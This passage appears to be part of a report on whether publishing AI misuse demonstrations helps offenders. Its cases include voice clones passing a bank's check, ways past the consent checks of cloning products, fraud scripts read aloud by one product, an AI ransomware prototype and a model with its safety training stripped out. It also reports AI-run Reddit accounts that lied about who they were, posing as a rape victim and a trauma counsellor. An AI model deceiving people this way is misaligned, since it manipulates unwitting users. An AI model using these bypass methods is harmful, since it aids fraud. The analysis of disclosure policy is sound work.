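Unlike Reuters, Francia and colleagues list what they will not release: the personalised messages, the data on individual participants, the interview recordings and transcripts, the original working files, and the numerical representations of the messages used for analysis. They will publish the analysis code and the overall results. They are withholding much of this material for privacy, since the messages mention people's jobs and hobbies, but they also cite the risk of misuse.

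The article still shows the structure of its prompt, with real names replaced by invented ones. It also reports which of three subjects made people most willing to click and which mistakes made them suspicious. A fraudster would learn more from those findings than from most of the withheld files. The prompt was so simple that printing it would give fraudsters little help, whereas Heiding and colleagues had put a lot of work into their prompt and had more reason to hide it.

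### A bank's voice check

Some banks let customers identify themselves over the telephone by speaking a set phrase. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox tested this check at Lloyds Bank in Britain with a clone of his own voice. According to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, he made the clone from about five minutes of speech using a free service from ElevenLabs. The bank's system rejected the clone several times but accepted it after some adjustments. Cox then gained access to the account's balance and recent transactions using only the clone and his date of birth.

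One success on one account doesn't show how often such an attack would work, but it contradicted the bank's website, which compared a customer's voice to a fingerprint. A fraudster could mainly learn from it that a free product could beat a check the bank had said was safe. They would still need a good recording of the victim and the victim's date of birth.

Vice printed the name of the bank, the name of the service, the length of the recording and an example of the adjustments that helped. It also printed details that would discourage a fraudster. Cox reported his failed attempts and the bank's statement that it had never seen a fraud of this kind, and he judged that most customers were probably still safer with the check than without it.

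A cloned voice could still beat bank security checks 21 months after Cox had shown that it could be done, the BBC reported in November 2024. In April 2026 Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited both Cox's article and the BBC report in letters to voice cloning companies about fraud.

### Reviews of cloning products

Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning companies' safeguards rather than a bank's. It tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings using six products. Only two had stronger safeguards than a tick-box, and these required a spoken consent statement or live audio. Consumer Reports explained how to defeat each check, and IT Brew and NBC Miami repeated the explanations.

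The press coverage also reported that a clone cost no more than five dollars with any of the products, and Thomas Claburn of The Register added that four of the companies asked new users only for a name and an email address. Anyone who signed up could see this. The methods for defeating the two stronger checks gave away more, because a fraudster might otherwise have given up on the products that had those checks.

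Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) accused Speechify, one of the four lax products, of unfair and deceptive practices. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared the complaint for regulators. They opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They report that Speechify accepted a false name at registration and asked for a set text to be read aloud, but didn't check what the speaker said. They then gave it scripts based on known frauds, and it read them all aloud.

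The complaint prints four of those scripts in full, including a call from a supposed grandchild in trouble, with directions for how the voice should sound. The complaint also links to a recording in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeats the message of a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters not to vote. The scripts come from known frauds, so established gangs already have equivalents. A beginner may have none, but could find the story, the product and the way past its safeguard in this one document.

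### Automated calls

In February 2025, students from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, took an automated calling system to an exhibition for congressional staff in Washington. According to MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*, the system collected public information about businesses, called them and spoke with them in a synthetic voice. The students played recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered, and planned to make live calls where possible. They gave no figures, such as how many calls they made or how many listeners mistook the voice for a human's.

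The group published audio samples, an outline of the system and the names of the commercial services it used, but no code. Naming the services gave away little, because any developer could have guessed them. The possible targets are more of a concern. MAIA's web page suggests several kinds of organisation that a caller might overwhelm, and one of the samples acts out an attack on emergency lines. That is a new idea for someone who had thought of automated calls only as a way to steal money, and it needs no technical explanation.

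Smith (2024), an analyst at the Australian security firm CyberCX, had gone much further a year earlier. He built a system that telephones employees, poses as their IT department and asks for a login code. He used only freely downloadable models on an ordinary graphics card, and needed less than 100 hours of computing to prepare more than 1,000 simulated conversations. His article names nearly every component, links to most of them, shows example prompts and gives some of the exact settings, but it does not include the code.

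Smith's demonstration had the most technical detail of these, but some of the weakest evidence. He prepared the conversations with an AI model playing the victims, and the article includes one example call, chosen because it went well. He reports no success rate with real employees.

Smith defends his openness by saying that all the technology was already public and nobody could take it back. The components were public, but he also had to work out how to make them run together fast enough for a phone call, and his article published that solution. The advantage this gave would-be misusers probably didn't last long. Hassan's letters quote September 2025 research by another security firm, NCC Group, which found that people with limited skill and money could clone voices in real time.

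OpenAI took nearly the opposite course with Voice Engine, a model that clones a voice from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 the company published samples of its output and let a small group of partners use it, but held back a general release because of the risk of misuse. A year later it still had not released the model widely. The preview showed that 15 seconds of audio was enough and let listeners judge the quality, but it did not give them the means to clone a voice. Smith had already cloned one from a 15-second recording with free software a month before the preview, although he described the result in his article as no better than passable.

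### Which details served the warning?

Hassan's letters give some idea of what a lawmaker takes from a demonstration. They cite Consumer Reports' finding that most products had no technical way to confirm consent, and its complaint that most of the companies did little to identify their customers. All they take from the bank tests is that a cloned voice can pass the check. They omit Cox's adjustments and the methods for defeating the stronger products. These are only one politician's letters, and an engineer repairing a product would need more detail, but could get it privately, as Google did.

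Judged by what their intended readers needed, the demonstrations could have lost a good deal.

| Demonstration | What carried the warning | What could have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Click rates, cost and detection results | The way past refusals |
| Reuters | Product names, the share who clicked, erratic refusals | The exact requests, and the advice on delaying suspicion |
| Francia and colleagues | The comparison with human writers | The example prompts |
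| Vice | The bank's name, the free product, the failed attempts | The adjustments to the clone |
| Consumer Reports | Product names and missing consent checks | How to defeat the two stronger checks |
| Consumer Federation of America | The failed safeguard and the product's acceptance of fraud scripts | The full text of the scripts |
| MAIA | The calls themselves | The names of the services, and the emergency-line recording |
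| Smith | Free parts and cheap hardware | The settings and most of the component list |

Most of the entries in the last column are details of method that could have been cut without changing the finding. MAIA's recording is different because it conveys an idea. Congressional staff may well need to know that emergency lines are vulnerable, but the students could have told them in person, since they were in the same room. Posting the recording publicly online added an audience that could do nothing to protect those lines.

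Some of the cuts would make the material less useful to other readers. Scientists can't check an experiment without knowing its method, so the offer by Heiding and colleagues to help with replication matters. Examples of fraudulent wording can also help possible victims recognise a fraud, so Reuters had a reason to show its readers part of an email. The Consumer Federation of America was writing to state attorneys general, who could have read the full scripts in a confidential appendix.

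The profit estimate by Heiding and colleagues is the hardest to classify as useful to defenders or to misusers. An official deciding whether to pay for better email filters needs to know whether automated phishing makes money, but so does a fraudster deciding whether to start. No redaction can keep the answer from the fraudster without also keeping it from the official.

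## What did disinformation demonstrations give away?

Propagandists need less instruction than fraudsters. Governments planted false stories and created fake journalists long before anyone could automate the writing, and propagandists can now automate it with the same AI that people use for homework and office memos. The early arguments were therefore more about whether to release the model than about whether to describe a method.

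### GPT-2, Grover and the two students

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, warned that people might misuse it, and released only the smallest of its four versions. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI hoped the delay would give researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to learn to mistrust what it reads. Meanwhile it let four research institutions study the model privately, and published samples from all four versions so that others could train detectors.

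The makers of Grover had the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion. Grover writes an article from a headline, and people found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written disinformation. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best existing detectors could tell such articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. The team concluded that defenders need strong generators, and that developers should therefore release them publicly. But the 92% applies to Grover's own articles, and a propagandist can choose a different generator. The result also better supports giving Grover to people who build detectors, as the team did at first, than giving it to everyone.

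In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that withholding a model works only if the model is hard to reproduce. Gokaslan and Cohen, two students at Brown University, reproduced many of GPT-2's results with no previous experience of language modelling. Google provided the computing, which would otherwise have cost about 50,000 dollars.

The students' replication of GPT-2 was easy partly because the Grover team had already published its code, which the students adapted, keeping most of its settings. The replication therefore shows that one laboratory can't keep a method back while others publish theirs, but not that withholding would fail if the whole field agreed to it. Connor Leahy, a researcher in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

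OpenAI found no evidence in 2019 that anyone had carried out the feared misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but these people showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believe that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. If so, the warning attracted would-be misusers, but not ones who could do much. States and organised criminals don't plan on public forums, so OpenAI could easily have missed them.

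Nobody can say whether GPT-2's nine-month delay prevented any harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommend staged release, and gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked 12 days later. The propagandists OpenAI later caught were using ChatGPT, which is far more capable than GPT-2 and open to almost anyone, so the delay probably made little difference to them.

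### From one video to a whole campaign

In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Within about a minute, the picture split to show the film-maker Jordan Peele supplying the voice. The video showed a very large audience that footage of a politician could be faked, but it gave little help with the hardest part, which was finding a good voice impressionist.

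CounterCloud, a 2023 project, automated much more. Its anonymous maker, who goes by Nea Paw, built a system that read news articles and selected which ones to answer. It then wrote articles arguing the other side and published them under the names of invented journalists, with photographs and biographies. It sometimes added fake reader comments or a spoken news bulletin, and it drafted replies to tweets. In one test, the system ran for three days without human help, mainly countering Russian state media. Paw judged the output convincing 90% of the time, but nobody tested it on readers.

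A Wired article reprinted by the Dhaka Tribune puts the system's total cost at about 400 dollars. According to Paw's own video, two people worked on the system for two months, and it then cost less than 400 dollars a month to run. Neither figure seems to include the two people's time, which was probably the largest expense.

Paw kept the website behind a password, never sent the tweets, and showed the material to Wired instead of the public. In the video, Paw describes going live as crossing a line, but also argues that a clearly labelled public version would do more good because people could see how the trick works. Paw did not release the system, but the programme of a hacker conference, Hackfest (2023), advertised a talk on its architecture, including the part that chose what to answer. That gave an outline of the method to people who could easily use it. It probably gave away little,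 though, because a competent programmer who had heard the idea could have sketched much the same steps.

CounterCloud showed that AI can produce propaganda cheaply, but it had no readers, so it couldn't show that the propaganda would influence anyone. The most informative recent demonstration adds a simulated audience. *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, describes a campaign that AI agents ran inside an artificial social network. People specified what the campaign should try to influence. The agents then developed narratives, set up their presence on the platform, published and amplified material, measured who saw it and used the measurements in later decisions.

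In Olejnik's experiment, AI agents measured the effect of their propaganda and adjusted to it, which CounterCloud didn't do. Advertisers have worked this way for years, so the experiment gave propagandists no new idea, but it did give them some evidence that AI agents can manage the whole cycle. The experiment deceived nobody because its users were simulated, but this also weakens the evidence, since simulated users may be easier to reach and persuade than real people, who ignore most of what they see.

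### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on real people instead. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, says they randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas. A researcher checked every reply before it was posted.

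| Type of reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Human replies (baseline) | 3% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% |
| AI using only the post | 17% |
| AI using the poster's guessed traits | 18% |

The draft describes the AI as three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline, which is probably an overestimate. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but left out the 583 that were later deleted. If none of those had yielded a delta, and they were spread evenly across the groups, the AI rates would fall to about 4%, 8% and 8%. The human baseline also includes every direct reply, however hasty, whereas the AI system wrote 16 drafts each time and posted the best one.

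The AI accounts also lied about who they were. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes one that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Nobody can tell from the results how much of the persuasion came from good arguments and how much from invented experience.

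A propagandist could learn from the table alone that guessing people's personal traits, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference. They could then skip that step. Removing the instructions to the AI from the draft would not have hidden this result.

The draft also warns that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities, because no forum user had said they suspected AI wrote the replies. But a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public.

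The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. The university at first replied that suppressing the study would be disproportionate to the importance of its findings, though it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The draft cites approval from the university's ethics committee, but the committee had also given the researchers non-binding advice to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible.

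The decision not to publish was a response to the ethical scandal, and it kept almost nothing from misusers. Retraction Watch had saved a copy of the draft, which names the models and describes each stage of the system, and 404 Media printed one of the prompts at length. The moderators had a better reason for opposing publication. They worried that it would normalise experimenting on communities without asking and encourage other academics to do it, which is a separate concern from helping propagandists.

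Some of the evidence was available without deceiving anyone. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum. A copy can't show how a real poster would respond, so the researchers ran their experiment on the live forum. But this meant subjecting more than a thousand unwitting people to what the researchers were warning about, and it gave everyone on the forum a reason to doubt strangers' stories.

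### How much can redaction protect?

Someone who demonstrates voice cloning can report the problem to the product's maker, leave out how to get past the safeguards, and wait for a fix. Disinformation offers fewer such chances, because a propagandist banned by one company can move to another or to a free model, and no vendor can patch people's readiness to believe a plausible stranger. Platforms can help a little. Reddit, for example, refined its detection tools after the Zurich experiment.

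Some details are still worth leaving out. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, argues that a sophisticated propagandist would use different models for different jobs. It also names a free model with its safety training removed and reports that it produced misinformation in 80% of tests. Policymakers need to know that people can easily strip out safeguards, but they don't need the model's name, which would save a propagandist some searching.

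Cuts like that make only a small difference. Demonstrators have far more control over whether they deceive the public, and the projects from BuzzFeed to Olejnik show that warning people about disinformation seldom requires deceiving them.

### Do real influence operations look like the demonstrations?

OpenAI regularly reports on covert campaigns that used its models. It rates how far they spread on a scale from 1, for activity that stays on one platform, to 6. Its June and October 2026 reports covered operations from China, Iran and Russia.

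| Activity | What the operators mainly used AI for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on tariffs | Comments and images | 1 |
| Chinese campaign on data centres | Comments and images | 2 |
| Iranian social media comments | Writing the comments | 2 |
| Iranian articles under false names | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Reports to superiors | 5 |

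The activities most like CounterCloud, in which AI produced material for fake accounts, reached the fewest people. The data centre campaign tried to exploit real worries about electricity prices, but OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, had predicted this difficulty, telling Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists write and translate more, but not reach people credibly.

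The Iranian operators solved that problem by pitching to editors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they used seven invented journalists, much as CounterCloud had, but placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. AI did matter here, because a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would print, according to Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

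The Russian operation relied mostly on people. It ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Its most far-reaching success began with an email sent in the name of a Peruvian education authority, which asked schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one school held such an event, the Polish press reported it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of their influence. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

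None of these operations looks much like the Zurich experiment or Olejnik's self-correcting campaign. But OpenAI sees only the propagandists who use its products and get caught, so a state that ran such a system on its own computers would not appear in these reports. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject, and CyberScoop notes that it is not a neutral party on data centres.

Propagandists may learn more from these reports than from the demonstrations. Of the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Experienced propagandists surely know this, but a newcomer might otherwise waste a year on fake accounts. Editors need the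 same finding to see that they are the target. OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had printed the Iranian articles, but journalists named two, and one, the Middle East Monitor, has since taken down the false authors' pages.

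## Do offenders copy what is published or publicised?

A newcomer to propaganda could save a year by reading OpenAI's reports, but nobody knows how many newcomers read them. Several kinds of evidence could show that offenders learn from demonstrations. An offender might mention a demonstration, as al-Zawahiri mentioned his enemies' warnings, or reuse its wording or code. Investigators might find a researcher's work in a criminal's software. Use of a technique might also rise soon after someone publicises it, while use of similar techniques does not. Such evidence exists in other fields, where security specialists have traced published attack code to real attacks and epidemiologists have compared suicide rates before and after prominent news reports.

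Evidence that an offender copied a published source is rare for AI misuse. The victim of a phone scam doesn't know what the caller had read, and the police have little reason to ask, since the answer seldom affects the charge. The original source also gets lost as people pass an idea on. If one person reads a news story and writes a forum post about it, people who learn from the post will credit the forum. Timing is hard to interpret too, because demonstrators and misusers get access to a new AI model at the same time. If fraud rises after a demonstration, the cause might be the model's release a few weeks earlier.

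The lack of reports tracing misuse to a demonstration is decent evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one, as some invented rates show. Suppose reporters cover 191 cases of misuse, the number that Marchal and colleagues collected. If demonstrations prompted one case in ten, and reporters found the source of the idea in one case in twenty, they would trace about one case to a demonstration (191 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.96), with a 38% chance of tracing none. If demonstrations prompted half the cases and reporters found the source in a fifth of them, they would trace about 19.

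Marchal and colleagues compared research with real attacks on AI systems, though they did not look for the source of offenders' ideas. They counted 28 uses of such tactics in research and only two outside it, neither of which was an attempt at fraud. One was a tool that protects artists' work from unauthorised copying, and the other was an uncensored chatbot. If criminals had quickly copied the researchers, the press would probably have found more cases, although such attacks can easily go unnoticed.

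### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals files so that its operator can demand payment. PromptLock contained written instructions for an AI model, which would write the harmful code during an attack. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for analysis.

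PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU). A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*) that a sample had reached ESET through VirusTotal, and Infosecurity Magazine adds that the team uploaded it during testing. In the team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) state that they released no usable samples. That is hard to reconcile with the upload, because the files contained the instructions to the model, which are the core of the design.

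ESET (2025) lists seven files, for Windows and Linux. It isn't publicly known who else downloaded them. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack when it made its announcement, but that was only a short time after the upload. A criminal with the files would still have had plenty to do, because the prototype can't break into a computer, spread to others or evade security software. The samples also used the smaller of the two models that NYU tested, which wrote the encryption correctly in only one of eight runs that otherwise worked. Raz and colleagues note that an attacker could correct for most of the errors.

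The paper may have revealed more than the files did. It explains how the parts fit together and why the team chose them, and it prints examples of the prompts and of the code that the models wrote. It also estimates that a complete attack uses about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model, and argues that such low costs would make smaller victims worth attacking. A skilled criminal could have worked out most of the design without the paper, but might well have found the cost estimate useful.

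At about the same time, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The criminal got help directly from the model and can hardly have learned from PromptLock, which had only just become public.

### DeepNude and WormGPT

The makers sold these two products to the public or to criminals, and journalists and security companies then warned about them. Neither product was a demonstration, but both are useful cases because the warnings drew attention to tools that anyone could buy.

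DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nude images, had been on sale since March 2019, according to Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019). On 26 June the news site Motherboard published a story about it, and other outlets followed. The Quint's *Deepfake app DeepNude shuts down after going viral* reports that people had trouble downloading the app that day because demand rose so sharply. The maker withdrew it the next day, citing the overloaded server and the potential for harm, according to Cole's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (2019).

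Poynter (2019) reported that by then the code had already spread across the internet. A version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, which had removed it by 9 July, according to a Cisco blog post.

Press coverage clearly sent people to DeepNude, but some of them were appalled or merely curious, and nobody counted how many made images. The coverage also ended official sales within two days, after the app had sold for three months without interference. Fake nudes later became a common form of abuse. Marchal and colleagues found paid "undressing" services in 2023 and 2024, and cases of bullies circulating fake nudes of high school students. But image generators had improved enormously since 2019, so these cases can't show how much the publicity for DeepNude contributed.

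WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, had a similar history. More than 100 news sites covered it, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*. Its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid for it. The maker also complained about the coverage and began to block some criminal uses. The security firm SOCRadar says WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day that interview appeared. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, blames the publicity.

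A reader commented under the Krebs article that the maker would have given up long before if journalists hadn't driven up sales with frightening stories. Sales figures by date could test that, but the maker gave only a total.

The security company LevelBlue records that a seller was already advertising a rival called FraudGPT before the end of July. That seller may have got the idea from the news, or from seeing WormGPT on sale on a forum. Later products are better evidence that publicity had an effect. Information Security Buzz describes one that used the WormGPT name but ran on Mixtral, a freely available model, instead of the older GPT-J behind the original. Its seller had copied the name but not the software. The name was worth copying because people had heard of it, and a hundred news stories must have helped make it known.

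The imitators may not have helped criminals much. Abnormal AI cites satisfied customers in WormGPT's sales thread, but the seller had an interest in favourable reviews there. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people asked for free access to such chatbots and speculated about them, but hardly anyone described a success. The makers of one much-reported product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Some buyers probably wasted their money on a product that the press had made sound better than it was.

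### Where offenders say they learn

On open forums, most offenders seem to learn from one another. Hughes and colleagues found that new members value company and belonging as much as knowledge, and don't want to learn from a chatbot instead. Members traded ways around AI models' safeguards, but seldom shared other prompts. From late 2024 they complained that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. A researcher who publishes a workaround months after testing it is therefore unlikely to help many of them, provided the AI company has fixed it.

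News reports reach these forums, and most of the talk there about cloned voices came from them. But interest in the news doesn't necessarily lead to crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, using posts and comments from 50,761 accounts between 2018 and January 2026. It sorted the communities by their role in fraud, from getting the technical tools to laundering the money. Members often discussed AI in the communities for sharing knowledge, but rarely in those for forging documents, attacking banks or laundering money.

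Some offenders may use AI at those later stages without discussing it. The study also found that the 8.8% of accounts that took part in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of everything posted. If one of these members picked up an idea from a demonstration, it could reach thousands of others without their hearing where it came from.

AI companies' threat reports for 2025 and 2026 mainly describe what people asked the models to do. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report on a cyber-espionage group that used a coding assistant to run widely available open-source tools on a larger scale. The group reused published code, but from established tools rather than a demonstration of AI misuse. Hughes and colleagues also warn that companies and security vendors rarely publish their data, and that vendors have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend.

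Because a company can't see what users read before opening its chatbot, it could instead search its records for users who paste in passages from a published demonstration, and compare their numbers in the weeks before and after publication. Researchers, teachers and journalists would paste in the same passages, so the company would have to look at what each user did next. Such a count would be better evidence of how much demonstrations help misusers than another account of a clever attack.

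### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The evidence is much clearer for car theft in the United States, where videos on TikTok and other platforms showed how to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars. Many of these cars lacked an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 models, compared with 96% of other makers' models.

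Insurers record the make of every stolen car, so the effect is visible in their claims data. The figures below come from IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) and the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The first and last figures are approximations calculated from the percentages and ratios in those reports.

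| Period | Yearly theft claims per 1,000 insured Kias and Hyundais |
|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | about 1 |
| First half of 2023 | 11.5 |
| Second half of 2023 | 11.7 |
| Second half of 2024 | about 5 |

Car theft in general also rose in these years, so the best estimate compares Kias and Hyundais with other cars. In *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, Rollins (2024) found that Kia and Hyundai thefts rose by more than 600% relative to thefts of other cars in the 15 months after the videos spread. This comparison controls for anything that affected all makes equally, such as a shortage of police.

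Some thieves knew the method before the videos spread it. USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023) dates the viral videos to the summer of 2022, but claims for these cars began to climb about two years earlier, in mid-2020. Many other people didn't know the method and could use it as soon as they learned it. Taking the video down made little difference. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, cited in a news digest by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association, says that the few weeks the original was online were long enough.

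Kia and Hyundai began offering a software fix in February 2023. Cars that received it had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars that didn't, and 52% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, perhaps because thieves broke in before discovering the car wouldn't start. These estimates account for differences such as the driver's age and the car's location, but owners who got the fix may have been more careful in other ways.

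The fix can't directly explain most of the later fall in claims. By December 2024 Hyundai had updated 41% of its eligible cars. A 46% reduction on those cars would cut claims for all eligible Hyundais by about 19%, but those claims had fallen by 71% from their peak in mid-2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the fix and greater awareness discouraged attempts even on cars that hadn't been updated. IIHS had also expected the fad to die out.

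Like an AI demonstration, the car theft videos publicly revealed a widespread weakness, and the people at risk could do little until a company acted. The range of viewers who didn't know the method but could use it was extremely wide, much wider than for the NYU paper. But the videos were worse than almost any AI demonstration because they gave exact instructions for a crime that took hardly any skill, and a thief could recognise a suitable car from the pavement. A fraudster who sees the film about Anna's father still has to find a family, clone a voice and collect the money.

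The videos also had a different purpose. Hadero (2023) describes the thefts as "performance crime", in which offenders film themselves for an audience. People can win admiration by copying a video of that kind, which isn't true of a film about a distressed father. The 600% rise therefore shows how far instructions can spread a crime under ideal conditions, and would be a very poor estimate of the effect of a typical AI demonstration.

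### How strong is the evidence for each route?

For AI, the best-supported way that publicity might help offenders is by drawing their attention to a tool or technique. People rushed to DeepNude on the day the press described it, later sellers reused WormGPT's name, and forum members discussed voice cloning because they had read about it. These cases show interest, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone committed a crime as a result.

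People do reuse code when it is a finished product, as the copies of DeepNude show. PromptLock, an unfinished prototype, has no known victims.

The car thefts are strong evidence that offenders copy published methods, but no offender in the AI cases has been shown to have followed a published demonstration. A method's simplicity probably matters more than whether it involves AI. A fraudulent telephone script that a beginner can read aloud is more like the car videos than PromptLock's design is.

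The evidence for normalisation is the weakest. The car thieves' desire for an audience suggests that it played some part, but Rollins's estimate can't separate the effect of admiration from that of instruction. On the crime forums, approval came from other members, who often mocked people for relying on AI. A consumer organisation's warning is unlikely to change their standards, though it might influence a teenager who has never visited such a forum.

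### Negligible, or unseen?

Sceptics can make a good argument from WormGPT that public demonstrations give offenders negligible help. WormGPT was made for criminals, sold to them and covered in more than 100 news stories, yet by its maker's count it attracted only about 200 paying customers. A technical paper with no product attached should attract far fewer offenders. Hughes and colleagues add that success in a well-equipped laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, because older methods are often cheaper and already fit their business. Offenders who do want AI can ask a model directly, as the ransomware developer described by Anthropic did.

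Those who suspect a hidden effect can argue that professionals and others with a reason to keep quiet don't post on open forums. Hughes and colleagues also point out that criminals rarely invent new technology. They adapt what companies, universities and governments have developed, so at least some knowledge must pass from published research to crime, even if it takes years and nobody records how.

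The effect could also be too small to detect but still cost victims a lot of money. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. If demonstrations had caused 2% of those losses, that would be about $18 million in one year, and no existing statistic would show it.

The sceptics have the better case on technical demonstrations, since the forum studies covered many of the people who might have used them and found little sign that they did. Their case is weaker on simple ideas and scripts, which offenders can use without discussing them on a forum. The car thefts also show that some offenders can know how to commit a crime for two years before a video spreads the method more widely.

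## How does security research decide what to disclose?

In 1851 British locksmiths were already arguing about methods that thieves might know and their victims did not. For decades the lockmaker Bramah had kept a lock in its Piccadilly window, with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. During the Great Exhibition an American locksmith, Alfred Charles Hobbs, opened a well-known lock by Bramah's rival Chubb within half an hour, though Chubb disputed this. He then picked the Bramah lock after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes the alarm that followed. The Times expressed fear that burglars would take up lock-picking, and some journalists left the method out of their reports.

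Tomlinson (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, called the fear that openly discussing the weaknesses of locks helps thieves a fallacy, because rogues "already know much more than we can teach them". He compared such discussion to the recent exposure of adulterated milk in London, which he said had taught customers to be careful without teaching milkmen anything new.

Burglars don't seem to have copied Hobbs. Tomlinson's explanation for this is probably wrong, because Hobbs's method was apparently new to British locksmiths, so few burglars can have known it. Burglars had easier ways in. The safe-maker George Price examined 36 safe-breakings from the 1860s and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. Churchill argues that the public contests led manufacturers to improve their locks and neglect the safes around them. In 1865 a gang robbed a London jeweller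 by forcing the door of his safe without touching the lock.

The dispute over disclosure resumed in 2003 over master keys, which open every lock in a building. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make a master key with little skill. He had spent some months privately telling locksmiths, police and security specialists about the flaw, and went public after seeing evidence that the details were circulating among criminals.

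In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze recounts that most of the angry letters from locksmiths about his method for copying master keys complained both that everyone already knew it and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought these complaints contradicted each other, but they could both be true if "everyone" meant everyone in the trade. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that the techniques were more than a century old and were taught in trade courses, but a tenant with a grudge might not have known them.

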